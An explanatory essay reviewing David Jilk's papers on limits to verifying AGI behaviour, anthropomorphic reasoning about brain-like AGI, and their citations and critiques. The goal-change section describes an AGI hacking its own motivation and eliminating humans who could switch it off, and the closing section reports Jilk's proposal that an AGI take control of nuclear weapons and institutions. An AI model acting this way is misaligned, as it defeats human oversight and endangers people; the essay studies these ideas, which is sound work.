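# David Jilk's papers on AI safety and their reception

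## The three papers, where they appeared and who cites them

David J. Jilk is a writer on AI safety with ties to eCortex, a small research company in Westminster, Colorado. In 2016 and 2017 he produced three papers about how much people can predict about the behaviour of a machine as capable as they are. He wrote two alone and the other with Seth Herd (his most regular collaborator), the psychologist Stephen Read and the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly. A grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds research on the dangers of powerful technologies, supported the two solo papers.

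Jilk never worked on AI safety full-time. In 2016 he described himself as a minority shareholder in eCortex and an occasional consultant to it. In *Develop Anthropomorphic AGI to Save Humanity from Itself* (2022), he called his engagement with the field intermittent and his views "fairly far outside the mainstream of current thinking". He sent this short statement to the Future Fund, a grant-maker offering prizes for arguments against its own assumptions about AI, and the fund's staff posted it online on 5 November 2022. By then he had also spent three years on a science fiction epic about the same questions.

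All three papers concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that equals or exceeds humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Neuromorphic AGI is AGI that engineers build by imitating the essential computations of the human brain. Jilk and his co-authors use "neuromorphic" to describe the computations, whatever hardware runs them, though many people use it for computer chips with a brain-like layout. In a note to their joint paper, they count deep learning, the training of many-layered networks of simulated neurons, as a neuromorphic method, and name Google DeepMind as a company that works mainly this way. But in his 2022 statement, Jilk wanted an AI that was "neuromorphic throughout", not only in how it perceives. The word therefore covers systems ranging from those that existed in 2017 to something close to an artificial person.

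Verification and validation are engineering terms. Suppose a company has a rule that its warehouse robot must never lift a load above a worker. Verification means checking that the robot follows the rule, and validation means checking that following the rule leads to the outcome people want, which here is that workers don't get hurt. A robot could pass verification but fail validation, for instance if it followed the rule but ran over a worker.

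An intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining series in which each AI system builds a more intelligent successor. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965. Jilk counts a system that rewrites itself as having built a successor, so the series doesn't require separate machines.

### What Jilk argues

*Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (the verification paper) argues that researchers should stop speaking of AGI as something they could prove safe. In 2015 Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark had listed verification and validation among the research priorities for safe AI, in a document that the Future of Life Institute published. Jilk, with funding from the institute, replied that neither can deliver certainty about a general AI. No automated procedure can determine, for every possible agent, whether it will follow a given set of rules. People can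 try to write proofs by hand, but the work is arduous and they must redo it each time the software changes. Validation is even harder, because it would take a complete model of the physical world, including the people in it. Jilk allowed that the same methods may be useful for narrow systems, and that they may give some confidence that one AGI design is safer than another.

In *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety*, Jilk, Herd and colleagues (2017) consider what to do without proof of safety. They defend predicting what an AI will do from what humans do and why, a practice that writers on AI risk often warn against. They accept the warning for other kinds of AGI, but think such reasoning is appropriate, and even crucial, for neuromorphic AGI because it would run on something like human drives and human learning. Their safety suggestions centre on basic drives toward social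 interaction. They think a system may need these drives to develop intelligence at all, and that designers could also use them to make it friendly to people.

Jilk argues in the last of the three papers, *Conceptual-Linguistic Superintelligence* (2017), that any AI able to sustain an uncontrolled intelligence explosion must have a "conceptual-linguistic faculty" much like the human one. He means the ability to link words to graded meanings drawn from experience and to think with both. He adds that the appearance of this faculty would be a warning sign, that an AI that had it would face the same existential worries about its successors that humans have about AI, and that such an AI would probably question its own values. He sets aside the case in which humans build a superintelligence directly, without an explosion. He says only that his conclusions "offer some comfort" and does not claim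 that an intelligence explosion would end well for humans.

Read in order, the papers form one line of thought. The joint paper links back to the first when it responds to the objection that a neuromorphic AGI could be less safe than other kinds. It answers that proving properties of any type of AGI will probably be hard, as Everitt, Lea and Hutter report in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018). In 2022 Jilk went further and argued that if nobody can be certain about any AGI, designs that resemble something familiar have an advantage. He called this a "devil you know" strategy. The concepts paper fits this line less well. It does not require a brain-like design, which Jilk calls only an appealing candidate. Yet it ends with a machine that weighs its future in human-like terms, and the joint paper makes that kind of prediction only for neuromorphic AGI. Jilk can avoid contradiction because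 he limits the resemblance to a single faculty, but the rest of the system might overrule that faculty, so it is unclear how reassuring the resemblance is.

### Where the papers appeared

Jilk released the verification paper as a preprint in April 2016. Two years later Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on the limits of controlling AI, included it in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security*, a collection from CRC Press. The book came out in 2018, but many bibliographies, including Jilk's own, date it 2019. It mixes newer work with established pieces, such as an essay on the ethics of AI by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Jilk's chapter is on pages 225 to 234. The chapter directly before it, "Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents", is by the same four people who wrote the joint paper, this time with Herd as first author. The abstract of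 Jilk's chapter is nearly the same as the preprint's, but he now describes the text as assembling "some classic and novel arguments" in one place. That description is fair, and it affects how much credit the paper should get, since some of its force comes from results that were decades old.

The joint paper was published the most conventionally of the three, in the *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* in 2017 (volume 29, pages 1337 to 1351). Its authors thank three anonymous referees for comments that led to considerable improvements.

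The concepts paper came out in December 2017 in the *Superintelligence* special issue of *Informatica*, a computing journal based in Slovenia. The guest editors were Ryan Carey, Matthijs Maas, Nell Watson and, again, Yampolskiy. They write in their introduction that the most important work on superintelligence often doesn't fit within any one discipline, and that they wanted essays which "use a full range of tools to evaluate and plan for superintelligence". They accepted seven papers and sorted them into two groups.

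Jilk's paper is one of four that try to describe the situation. Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor wrote about how superintelligence could cause or prevent suffering on an astronomical scale. Another team surveyed how AI might extend the human lifespan. Seth Baum, Anthony Barrett and Yampolskiy built a fault-tree model, a diagram of the steps that would lead to a catastrophe, and used it to find where Bostrom and the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel disagree. The other three papers propose research. Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay wrote two of these, one on the values that humans share with other mammals and one on computer algebra systems as simple question-answering "oracles". Daniel Eth argued for faster work on nanoscale neural probes, so that the first AGI is more likely to be a copy of a whole human brain than a neuromorphic design or one built from scratch. Eth thus preferred a different brain-based route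 from the one Jilk and his co-authors had written about that year.

The guest editors summarise Jilk's paper in one sentence, saying that he reviews the ingredients and dynamics of an intelligence explosion and argues for the conceptual-linguistic faculty. They do not assess the argument. The journal's editor-in-chief, Matjaž Gams, does not mention Jilk in his introduction, which is mostly about a recent AI conference. But he expresses doubt about the issue's theme, writing that AI "stubbornly lacks general intelligence" and that it may be better to worry less about a machine that surpasses humans in everything and more about technical progress and its uses.

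The same editor published two of the three papers. Gams adds that colleagues at the Future of Life Institute helped him find Yampolskiy, so the institute that funded Jilk's solo papers also helped provide a venue for one of them. None of this is improper, and in 2017 the field was small enough that such overlaps were hard to avoid. *Informatica* also requires at least two referees from outside the author's country, and Jilk thanks two anonymous reviewers "who drove many key elaborations and qualifications". But publication in these places is weak evidence that researchers outside this circle were interested.

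### Who cites them

At least five later works, two of them by Yampolskiy, cite one or more of the three papers. In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016), Yampolskiy quoted the verification paper within months of its release, in a series of quotations from people who doubt that anyone can fully verify an intelligent system. He used Jilk's conclusion as support without going through the reasoning behind it. He also thanked Jilk, among others, for proofreading a draft. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he repeated his sentence about Jilk's "language of certainty" almost word for word, so the two citations reflect a single reading of the paper.

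Jilk in turn cites Yampolskiy's verifier paper, which cites him. He does so in the concepts paper to support the point that any means of verification is itself open to error, and doesn't cite his own earlier paper for it.

A third citation is probably Jilk's own. *An Objective Laboratory Protocol for Evaluating Cognition of Non-Human Systems* (2021) cites the concepts paper. Its author thanks Seth Herd and Kristin Lindquist, the same two people Jilk thanks in both of his solo papers.

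That leaves two works by people with no evident tie to Jilk. One is the 2018 survey of the field by Everitt and colleagues, who summarise the concepts paper in a single sentence and briefly discuss the joint paper, with objections. This is limited evidence of Jilk's standing, because they set out to provide an up-to-date collection of references and cite five of the seven papers in the *Informatica* issue. They also thank Sotala and Eth, two contributors to that issue, for comments. Including a paper in such a survey shows that they thought it was relevant, but not necessarily that they found it persuasive.

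The other is an online series by Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AGI. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, he calls the joint paper "generally quite reasonable" and largely consistent with his own account. This is the most useful of the five citations as evidence, because Byrnes had worked out a detailed position and could say where the paper agreed with it. When the Future Fund posted Jilk's statement in 2022, Byrnes replied in the comments and pointed readers to his discussion.

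Only the joint paper has received real discussion, from Everitt and colleagues and from Byrnes. The concepts paper has received one sentence in a survey and a probable self-citation. Yampolskiy is the only author among the five citing works to cite the verification paper, the most formal of the three. None of the five is by Jilk's co-authors, though one of them, Herd, commented on both solo papers and was lead author of the neighbouring chapter in Yampolskiy's book.

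An automatic index would probably add other names, but its total would need careful interpretation. The verification paper exists as a preprint and as a chapter dated two different ways in bibliographies, so an index may split its citations across several records. Byrnes published on a web forum, which a journal index will miss. The total would also give Yampolskiy's repeated sentence more weight than Byrnes's discussion.

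Even a perfect citation count would measure only how many authors thought the papers worth citing, not whether the reasoning is sound. On the evidence here, not many did, and fewer still engaged with the reasoning. The central result of the verification paper follows from a theorem of 1953, and anyone who knows that theorem can reach much the same conclusion without having heard of Jilk. Agreement with him in later work is therefore no sign of his influence unless the work cites him. In 2022, Jilk wrote that it was his "impression" that researchers had since given up on certainty about AGI, but he took no credit for the change.

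## Can an AI agent's good behaviour be proved?

Software companies often test every new version of a program automatically before release. Developers of a powerful AI agent would like a stronger check, a program that reads the agent's code and reports whether the agent will always obey a set of rules. In *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, Jilk (2016) argues that nobody can write such a program for agents in general.

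### The theorem

Jilk adapts a model of an agent from Marcus Hutter, an AI theorist. The agent alternates between taking an action and receiving a percept (the input from its sensors). A history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far, ending with a percept. The agent's policy, *P*, assigns a next action to every history. Jilk calls the set of good histories, *G*, a deontology. Every history outside *G* is bad.

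He requires *G* to be non-trivial, so that some histories are good and some are bad. He also requires it to be viable, which should mean that an agent that has behaved well so far can always continue to do so. His definition of "viable" has two parts:

- The empty history, before the agent has done anything, is in *G*.
- For every history in *G* and every percept *x′*, there is some action *y′* such that adding *y′* and then *x′* gives another history in *G*.

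*V* is the set of policies that, after every history in *G*, pick an action that leads to another history in *G* whichever percept follows. Verifying an agent means showing that its policy belongs to *V*. This is slightly stricter than showing that the agent never misbehaves, because the policy must also choose well after good histories that the agent would never produce, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.

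Jilk then appeals to Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Under this theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given non-trivial property, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. Jilk describes one policy inside *V* and one outside it, and concludes that no algorithm can decide which agents belong to *V*. He calls the result "unsurprising" and notes that Yudkowsky had mentioned the essence of it, without proof, in 2008. Jilk wanted to make its scope explicit.

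The warehouse robot that must never lift a load above a worker can show why the theorem is true. Let Q be any computer program, and suppose the robot runs Q for one step on its first cycle, two steps on its second, and so on, starting from the beginning each time. The robot obeys the rule until Q finishes, then lifts a load above the next worker it sees. It is therefore safe if and only if Q runs for ever. A checker that worked on every robot would reveal, for every program, whether it ever halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. The difficulty doesn't come from the robot freezing, because it responds on every cycle.

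Now suppose the robot has a filter between its program and its motors. Whenever the sensors report a worker below, the filter replaces any command to lift with a command to stop. An engineer who knows nothing about Q can inspect the filter and prove that this robot obeys the rule. Rice's theorem is compatible with this easy proof because it rules out a single method that works for all agents, but doesn't determine how hard any one agent is to verify.

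### A gap in the proof

Jilk's proof has a gap, identified here by checking his definitions rather than from published criticism. In each cycle, the agent acts before the percept arrives. Viability requires only that for every percept there is some good action, so the good action may depend on a percept the agent hasn't yet received. But a policy in *V* must pick one action that is good whichever percept follows. Jilk assumes that viability guarantees such an action, and it doesn't.

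The theorem as Jilk states it is false. A counterexample is an agent that must call each coin toss before the coin lands, where *G* contains only the histories in which every call matches the next percept. This *G* is non-trivial, and it is viable in Jilk's sense because for each way the coin can land, there is a call that would have been right. But no policy can guarantee correct calls, so *V* is empty. A checker for this *G* is easy to write, because it can answer "no" for every agent.

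Jilk defines a condition that would repair the proof, consequence-independence, but doesn't require it. A deontology is consequence-independent if the final percept makes no difference to whether a history is good. Viability guarantees an action that is good for one percept, and consequence-independence would make that action good for every percept. A less restrictive repair is to redefine viability to require one action that is good for every percept.

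The proof also requires that some computable policy comply with *G*, because Rice's theorem concerns only what programs can compute. Suppose the agent must output on each cycle whether the next program in some standard list ever halts, and *G* contains only the histories with correct answers. This *G* is non-trivial, viable and consequence-independent, but no program can comply with it, so a checker that always answers "no" is again correct. Assuming that an algorithm can tell whether any given history is good is enough to rule out such cases, because a program can then comply by trying possible actions until it finds one that keeps the history good.

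With these added conditions, the theorem holds. They limit Jilk's result only slightly, since the warehouse rule and most rules like it meet them. They also make it clearer that the theorem covers rules that can be checked when the agent acts, not rules that depend on the action's outcome.

### Manual proofs, filters and the physical world

Most of Jilk's paper is about what people could do without a universal checker. One option is to prove by hand that a particular agent obeys the rules. Yudkowsky had cited microprocessors as designs that engineers verify in roughly this way. Jilk replies that chip designers work to a stable specification, because people already know how to make a chip that works. Nobody knew how to build AGI, so its developers would keep changing the design and restarting the proof. If the agent learns, the proof must also cover every history it could learn from. Jilk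 expects this burden to be very high "without some breakthrough innovation" in software theorem proving. Progress in automated proof could therefore weaken this part of his case, though it wouldn't affect the theorem.

He is more hopeful about a filter like the one on the robot. He calls it a "deontological governor" and compares it to the "ethical governor" that the roboticist Ronald Arkin had proposed for armed robots. The governor reads the history and the agent's proposed action, and passes the action on only if the result stays in *G*. Otherwise it substitutes a good action. Jilk says a good action always exists if *G* is viable. This claim has the same gap as before, and the same condition closes it. Developers would have to verify the governor only once, and it would keep working even as the agent learned or they rewrote the rest of its code.

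The governor depends on what the agent's signals mean, so each project would need a different one, and a new sensor or motor would require new rules. The rules must also forbid the agent from tampering with the governor. A harder problem arises if the agent can build other agents. To determine whether building one is a good action, the governor would have to decide whether the new agent would always behave well, and no algorithm can do that for every possible agent. Developers could require each successor to carry the same governor, but the successor would then need the same kinds of input and output, and Jilk doubts that an algorithm could always tell whether the governor was properly installed.

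Even a perfect governor enforces only the rules people gave it. To validate those rules, someone would have to work out which motor commands lead to harm under which patterns of light and sound. Jilk points out that physics is incomplete and that chaotic systems can't be predicted far ahead even when their laws are known. The agent will also deal with people, and psychology and sociology are far less predictive than physics. Developers could restrict what the agent can do, but this makes it less general, and they can't tell which restrictions are sufficient without predicting the consequences.

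This argument, the strongest in the paper, does not rely on a theorem. It would still apply if someone found an easy way to verify any agent. It is less precise than the theorem, though, because it shows that certainty about outcomes is unattainable but not how much uncertainty remains.

Jilk's last target is a layered design, in which a logical component makes decisions and other software handles perception and movement. In 2013, Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and Matthew Webster had proposed verifying the decision-making layer of such systems. To show what can go wrong, Jilk imagines a component whose only outputs are "good" and "bad", representing what it intends the whole agent to do. Its developers can easily prove that it always outputs "good". The agent then has "provably good intentions", but the rest of the software determines what it does.

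Real layered designs are less empty than this, but he thinks they share the flaw. A system might contain the rule "never kill a human" in logical form, but its designers must then specify what counts as killing. If they list methods and weapons, the list will be incomplete, and an agent that gains from a death may find a method that isn't on it. If they forbid the agent to cause a death, they have to define "cause", which raises hard questions about risk and responsibility.

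### Yampolskiy and other impossibility results

Yampolskiy cites the theorem to support a different argument. In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* he argues that every proof needs a checker, which might itself be faulty and need checking, and so on without end. More checking raises confidence but can't bring it to 100%. That is true of any mathematical proof, whereas Jilk's theorem concerns the lack of a general method and casts no doubt on individual proofs. Besides the remark about "language of certainty", Yampolskiy quotes Jilk's statement that "there cannot be a general automated procedure" for verifying agents. He mentions Rice's theorem separately, in a list of further obstacles, and doesn't connect it with Jilk.

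Yampolskiy repeats these remarks in *On Controllability of AI* and follows them with a much longer quotation from the 2017 joint paper. In the quoted passage, Jilk and his co-authors condense the verification argument into five points to show that brain-like AI is no harder to verify than other AI. Yampolskiy presents the passage as evidence that people cannot fully control advanced AI. Jilk's theorem doesn't imply this, since people can control a particular system without having a method for verifying every system.

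*Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey by Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), catalogues theorems that limit what AI can do or what people can know about it. None of its 103 references is to Jilk, though his work was obviously relevant. The survey lists unverifiability as a consequence of Rice's theorem and attributes it to Yampolskiy's own paper. It also mentions van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's extension of Rice's theorem to robot programs, which addresses almost the same question as Jilk.

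Ten years after Jilk, Gumbau Mezquita reached a similar result by the same method in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026). He defines a safety property as a set of computable functions and applies Rice's theorem to it. He credits Yampolskiy with the term "unverifiability" and doesn't cite Jilk.

Gumbau Mezquita also asks whether a system that is safe now will stay safe after it rewrites itself, which resembles Jilk's worry about successors. He concludes that no algorithm can tell in advance, but his example contradicts this. In it, a function is "safe" if it gives an answer for every input, and rewriting always produces a function that answers for at most one input. The prediction is therefore easy, because every safe system becomes unsafe. His conclusion does hold for some other kinds of rewriting, such as one where the new version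 misbehaves if the old one would ever have produced a certain output.

### The case for provable safety

Engineers need to verify only the program they are about to run, not every possible program, and they can design it with the proof in mind. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) make this case in detail in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, by which they mean that it does what its designers intend. But they argue that engineers can combine components with proven properties in ways that preserve those properties.

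An ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of computation on an input of fixed size, so it always halts, and a checker could in principle try every input. In practice there are far too many. An input of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of plain text, has 2^1000 possible values, a number with 302 digits. Melo and colleagues therefore prefer a filter much like Jilk's governor, in which a "judge" program inspects each output and replaces any it rejects with one it accepts. They and Jilk agree that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge.

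A network that always halts can still be part of an agent that runs in an endless loop. A preprint version, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), proposes that the whole agent must also reach a final state within a limited number of steps. This removes the obstacle in the robot example. If the robot without a filter has to shut down after a million cycles, a checker can run Q for a million steps and see whether it finishes. But as Melo and colleagues acknowledge, the answer may still be that the agent behaves badly. The limit also rules out agents that people want to run indefinitely.

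Gumbau Mezquita replies that the restriction helps only with one system at a time. He accepts that a checker can examine any fixed, finite system exhaustively, though in the worst case this would take an impractical amount of computation. Melo and colleagues had already conceded that exhaustive checking is intractable. Gumbau Mezquita then cites Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide whether a property holds across all finite systems. In his view an AGI needs this wider guarantee, because it might rewrite itself into any of them. This objection is strong for a system that can change itself without limit, but much weaker if a developer certifies one version and prevents further changes.

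Jilk's complaint against some of the researchers he criticised for using "language of certainty" is mostly about wording, because they had not claimed certainty. He objects to words such as "ensure", "guarantee" and "prove" in work by Bostrom, by Yudkowsky, and by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark. Yet in 2013 Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, had written that nobody should take "provable safety" to mean a 100% guarantee. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* quotes this disclaimer immediately before it cites Jilk.

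Jilk has a better case against the belief that a proof with no errors would make an AI safe. The disclaimer doesn't rule out this belief, because Muehlhauser's reason for caution was that formal reasoning may contain undetected errors. Jilk's argument about validation shows that the belief is wrong, because a flawless proof about actions can rest on rules that lead to bad outcomes. The argument is still relevant because, according to Melo and colleagues, Tegmark and Steve Omohundro advocate provably safe systems as the only viable path to controllable AGI.

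Safety engineers usually ask for a limit on the failure rate rather than a proof that failure is impossible. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, define assurance as a justified claim that failures will stay below some limit, such as one in a million uses. The limit is typically one in a billion for the most critical computer systems. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a survey of 262 papers on AI agents, likewise describes the goal as "bounded acceptable behavior over time". Jilk leaves such standards out of his formal treatment, so his theorem doesn't count against them. Despite their impossibility results, Brcic and Yampolskiy say that probabilistic guarantees are attainable.

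A bound still needs evidence, and in the 2025 revision of their report, Bloomfield and Rushby argue that testing alone can't support claims of very low failure rates. Engineers must also understand how the system works, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for AI that learns from examples. They call proposals for "Guaranteed Safe AI" speculative, and recommend trusting the AI as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler guards. But a guard on a self-driving car has to locate the other cars, which usually takes AI. The warehouse filter has the same weakness, since its proof covers the sensor readings and not whether a worker is actually there. Bloomfield and Rushby would reduce the danger with varied sensors and several layers of guards. They also count on recovering from some failures, and warn that this strategy doesn't directly apply where a failure would be irreversible.

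## Can brain-like AI be judged by human psychology?

In *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety*, Jilk, Herd and colleagues argue that developers could judge a brain-like AI from what people know about human motives and behaviour. Parents judge a new babysitter in a similar way. They can't prove that the babysitter will treat their child well, so they rely on references and on what they know about people, such as that most adults feel protective toward small children.

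### The case for human comparisons

We can predict how people will behave because they have similar motives. A guest who hasn't eaten all day will probably want dinner, and a child whose classmates ignore her will probably be upset. Most AI designs contain nothing like hunger or loneliness, so we have no basis for making such predictions about them. Engineers building neuromorphic AGI would copy the computations behind human behaviour, so similar causes should have similar effects. As Everitt and colleagues describe the proposal, designers could use the extensive knowledge of human drives to anticipate dangers and plan the system's training.

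The argument depends on how closely the AI resembles the human brain. Jilk and his co-authors count deep learning as neuromorphic, but a network can recognise faces in a roughly brain-like way without having a desire for company. Human psychology is a guide to a machine's behaviour only if the machine's motives work like a person's.

This is why the authors concentrate on basic drives, especially social ones. These are built-in motivations that operate before a child has concepts or words. The authors cite research on newborns' preference for faces. A baby who likes looking at faces spends a lot of time with the people who will teach her to talk. An AGI with a similar drive might learn more from people and also come to care about them.

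A summary of the paper on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and research, attributes more specific proposals to Jilk and colleagues. The social drives would include caregiving, affiliation and cooperation, and rewards would be satiable, so that each one shrinks as the need behind it is met. The standard example of an insatiable AI is the paperclip maximiser, which turns the whole Earth into paperclips because one more is always better. An AI with satiable rewards would have little reason to continue once it had made enough, just as a person stops eating when full. Some danger would remain, because an agent that is satisfied today may still gather resources to make sure it is satisfied tomorrow.

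The last proposal is to raise the AGI among people who treat it well and set a moral example. Writers on AI safety often ridicule the idea of raising an AI in a loving family, and Byrnes points out in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward* that people who raise wolves or chimpanzees this way sometimes get badly hurt. But he notes that Jilk and his co-authors are less naive, since they would install human-like social instincts first. Upbringing can also go wrong in a system that learns as children do. The authors cite a 1961 study by Albert Bandura and colleagues in which children imitated aggressive adults.

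### The orthogonality thesis

According to the same summary, Jilk and his colleagues also dispute the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that essentially any level of intelligence is compatible with any type of goal. If he is right, a brilliant AI could do nothing but calculate digits of pi and never conclude that this was pointless. Jilk and his colleagues reply that in a neuromorphic AGI, drives and intelligence would probably be intertwined, because the drives shape what the system learns.

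This could be true without refuting Bostrom, because his thesis is about what is possible across all designs and the reply concerns only one family of them. The reply does suggest that developers of brain-like AI couldn't give a finished intelligence just any goal they liked.

A brain-like AGI would not necessarily be kind, either. The drives that help a child learn, such as interest in faces and voices, may be different from those that make an adult compassionate. Some highly intelligent people have little compassion. Byrnes sees no obvious link between intelligence and good motives in humans. He admires the mathematician Emmy Noether as a person, but emphatically does not admire the physicist William Shockley.

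### Why a near-copy of the brain might be less safe

Warnings against anthropomorphism don't settle whether the proposal is good. Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay distinguish anthropomorphic bias, assuming that an arbitrary agent will behave like a human, from anthropomorphic design, deliberately building an agent that does. The joint paper defends anthropomorphic design. In his 2022 essay, Jilk similarly argues that people can choose to give an AI human characteristics even if AI in general needn't have any.

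Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, objects to "unconditional anthropomorphism", the unexamined assumption that any sufficiently capable AI must resemble an animal. Animals are single actors whose ancestors had to survive to reproduce, and AI systems have no such history. Drexler adds that models of perfectly rational agents are anthropomorphic too, because their inventors intended them as idealised humans, so a writer who rejects comparisons with real people may still be anthropomorphising AI by using these models.

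Jilk and his co-authors make a conditional claim, so they avoid this mistake. But Drexler's view raises the question of why anyone should build a human-like agent. Everitt and colleagues report his suggestion that increasingly automated AI research could reach superhuman intelligence without any agent that plans toward a goal. They also report that Bostrom and the writer Gwern worry that developers would be too tempted to turn such tools into agents.

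Bostrom and Yudkowsky object more directly that even an exact software copy of a decent person's brain might behave less morally than the original, because its surroundings and abilities would be very different. A neuromorphic AGI could be worse, because it is only an approximate copy and may lack whatever kept the person decent. Engineers might, for example, reproduce ambition but not compassion. The result would seem familiar enough for people to trust it, even though it lacked what made the original person trustworthy.

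Everitt and colleagues call proposals to model AI on the human brain "controversial" for these reasons. Jilk replies that no type of AGI is likely to be easy to prove safe. This addresses critics who think other designs will come with proofs, but not the charge that a near-copy of the brain would probably behave worse. The reviewers leave open whether any other method will lead to mathematical guarantees that deserve more trust than a brain-like system.

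The disagreement therefore depends on whether engineers can build human-like drives accurately and whether those drives would stay benign in an agent far more powerful than any person.

### Can engineers copy human drives?

Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Seth Herd*, a page on the Future of Life Institute's website, describes a project on brain-style motivation for which the institute recommended $98,400. Herd and Jilk had concluded that the mammalian motivational system was relatively well understood, which made it plausible that someone would base an AGI on it. Most safety research assumed a machine that maximises a goal, so they thought brain-style systems needed more attention. They planned to test whether a simple model of one would stay stable as it learned.

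Scientists did, however, understand fairly well how brains learn from rewards in general. Making an AGI care about people also requires knowing which built-in rewards lead humans to care about people. Byrnes, who has worked on this for years, calls it an open problem. He agrees with Jilk and his co-authors that the first step is to reverse-engineer human social instincts, which he would then edit before putting them into a machine. But he doubts that the copy will be complete. He suggests that we might realistically hope to understand the 20% of the brain circuitry that produces 80% of human social intuitions.

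An incomplete copy changes the kind of safety argument developers can make. If an AGI were within the human range in every respect, everything people know about humans would apply to it. Byrnes thinks it almost certainly won't be, since it will probably lack a human body and a human childhood, and may have many more simulated neurons than a brain could hold. Developers would then need a detailed theory of how instincts and experience combine to produce moral behaviour, which he compares to a textbook that nobody has written yet. Byrnes agrees with much of the joint paper, but his objection is the strongest reason to doubt its conclusions.

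Small errors may matter a great deal. One commenter on Jilk's 2022 essay argued that a mind very close to the human norm could still be severely paranoid. Human institutions cope with this because colleagues can remove someone who is dangerously irrational, and a group can stop any member who tries to seize power. An AGI that thought millions of times faster than its colleagues might escape these checks. Another commenter asked why the AGI would respond to a caring upbringing as a well-behaved child does, a question the essay is too short to answer.

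Some researchers would rather copy only the best parts of the brain. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues review ways neuroscience could make AI safer. Like Jilk, they see an advantage in a kind of intelligence that people have experience dealing with. But they warn that a naive copy of the brain would reproduce human weaknesses. They recommend selecting traits such as robust perception and the capacity to cooperate, whereas Jilk wanted a brain-like design throughout. They also remark that many earlier proposals exist only in white papers, blog posts and talks, citing Byrnes's series and three other works, none of them by Jilk. Sarma and Hay also suggest a selective approach, which would start with the values that all mammals share and use machine learning to infer the details from human behaviour.

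Selective copying has a drawback that Jilk's approach partly avoids. Each time designers remove a human flaw, the system becomes less like the humans whose behaviour is supposed to predict its own. For instance, Byrnes would like to leave out the pleasure people take in an enemy's suffering. But he suspects that people understand others partly by briefly feeling what they feel, so removing an emotion completely might damage the AGI's empathy.

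*Position Paper* (2025), subtitled "Bounded Alignment", is closer to Jilk's position. It argues that expectations about AGI safety should draw much more on animals and especially humans, because they are the only existing examples of general intelligence. The resemblance isn't evidence that Jilk influenced it.

Upbringing raises practical problems even if the drives are right. Byrnes estimates that a brain-like AGI might run 1,000 times faster than a brain, and so could have 20 years of experience in a week. If its training required thousands of hours of conversation with a human family, those hours would take up most of the schedule, and a rival that skipped them would finish first. He suggests that the AGI could learn mainly by watching videos of people, which can be sped up. In a passage added in January 2026, he warns that a system that keeps learning will be shaped by the real world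 long after its designers lose control of its surroundings.

### How a brain-like AI's goals could change

Even an AGI that starts out friendly may not stay that way. Herd, Read and colleagues, in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, their chapter in Yampolskiy's collection, describe four ways its effective goals could change:

- **Motivation drift:** the agent's preferences change, as when a person learns to like mushrooms.
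- **Representation drift:** the agent's understanding of the world changes, so it applies the same goal differently. Someone who decides that cows are pets may start protecting cows.
- **Motivation hacking:** the agent deliberately edits its own motivational system to make it easier to satisfy.
- **Representation hacking:** the agent deliberately changes its picture of the world so that its goals seem fulfilled. An agent that values rabbits might simulate them instead of looking after real ones.

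Humans are prone to motivation drift because anything that predicts a reward can become rewarding in itself. This is why people want money, and why some collect stamps while their neighbours go hungry. Giving an AGI fixed goals could counter this, but it makes representation drift more dangerous. A machine with the fixed goal of making people happy might learn more about the brain and conclude that it should force them to take heroin.

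Herd and colleagues think human flexibility offers some protection against representation drift. A Christian who helps the poor in order to reach heaven may keep helping after she loses her faith, because she has come to value helping for its own sake. If an AGI's values spread in the same way, a change in one belief would be less likely to overturn them all. However, a human-like motivational system also allows motivation drift.

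It also makes motivation hacking more likely. An agent offered an implant that provides permanent ecstasy, with no side effects or loss of health, will refuse it if it judges the implant by its present goals, because those goals would go unmet. An agent that wants to maximize its total future reward will accept, and humans appear to be at least partly of this kind. An AGI that could rewrite itself could give itself the equivalent of this implant. It might then decide to eliminate humans because they could switch it off.

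One defence against motivation hacking is to make the agent predict the effects of each action on the world and judge them by its current goals. This takes far more computation than relying on what has been rewarding in the past. The chapter suggests a compromise in which the agent uses the quick method to direct its thoughts and the slow one to choose its actions. It concludes that preventing motivation hacking seems possible in principle but may be too difficult in practice. Human psychology is of limited help here because no existing drug gives people lasting bliss without drawbacks.

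### Would the drives stay benign in a more powerful agent?

The chapter also makes the very hopeful assumption that most humans are "(arguably) benevolent enough" that, with almost unlimited power, they would probably make other people much better off and prevent disasters such as nuclear war.

Jilk's 2022 essay relies on a similar hope. He cites Martin Hellman's estimate that the risk of nuclear war is 1% a year, which adds up to 54% by 2100 if it stays constant. He doubts that politics can reduce such risks enough, and thinks a well-aligned AGI may be humanity's only chance of survival. People would raise this AGI much like a child, and it would later take control of nuclear weapons and, to some extent, human institutions. He accepts that some readers will find this dystopian.

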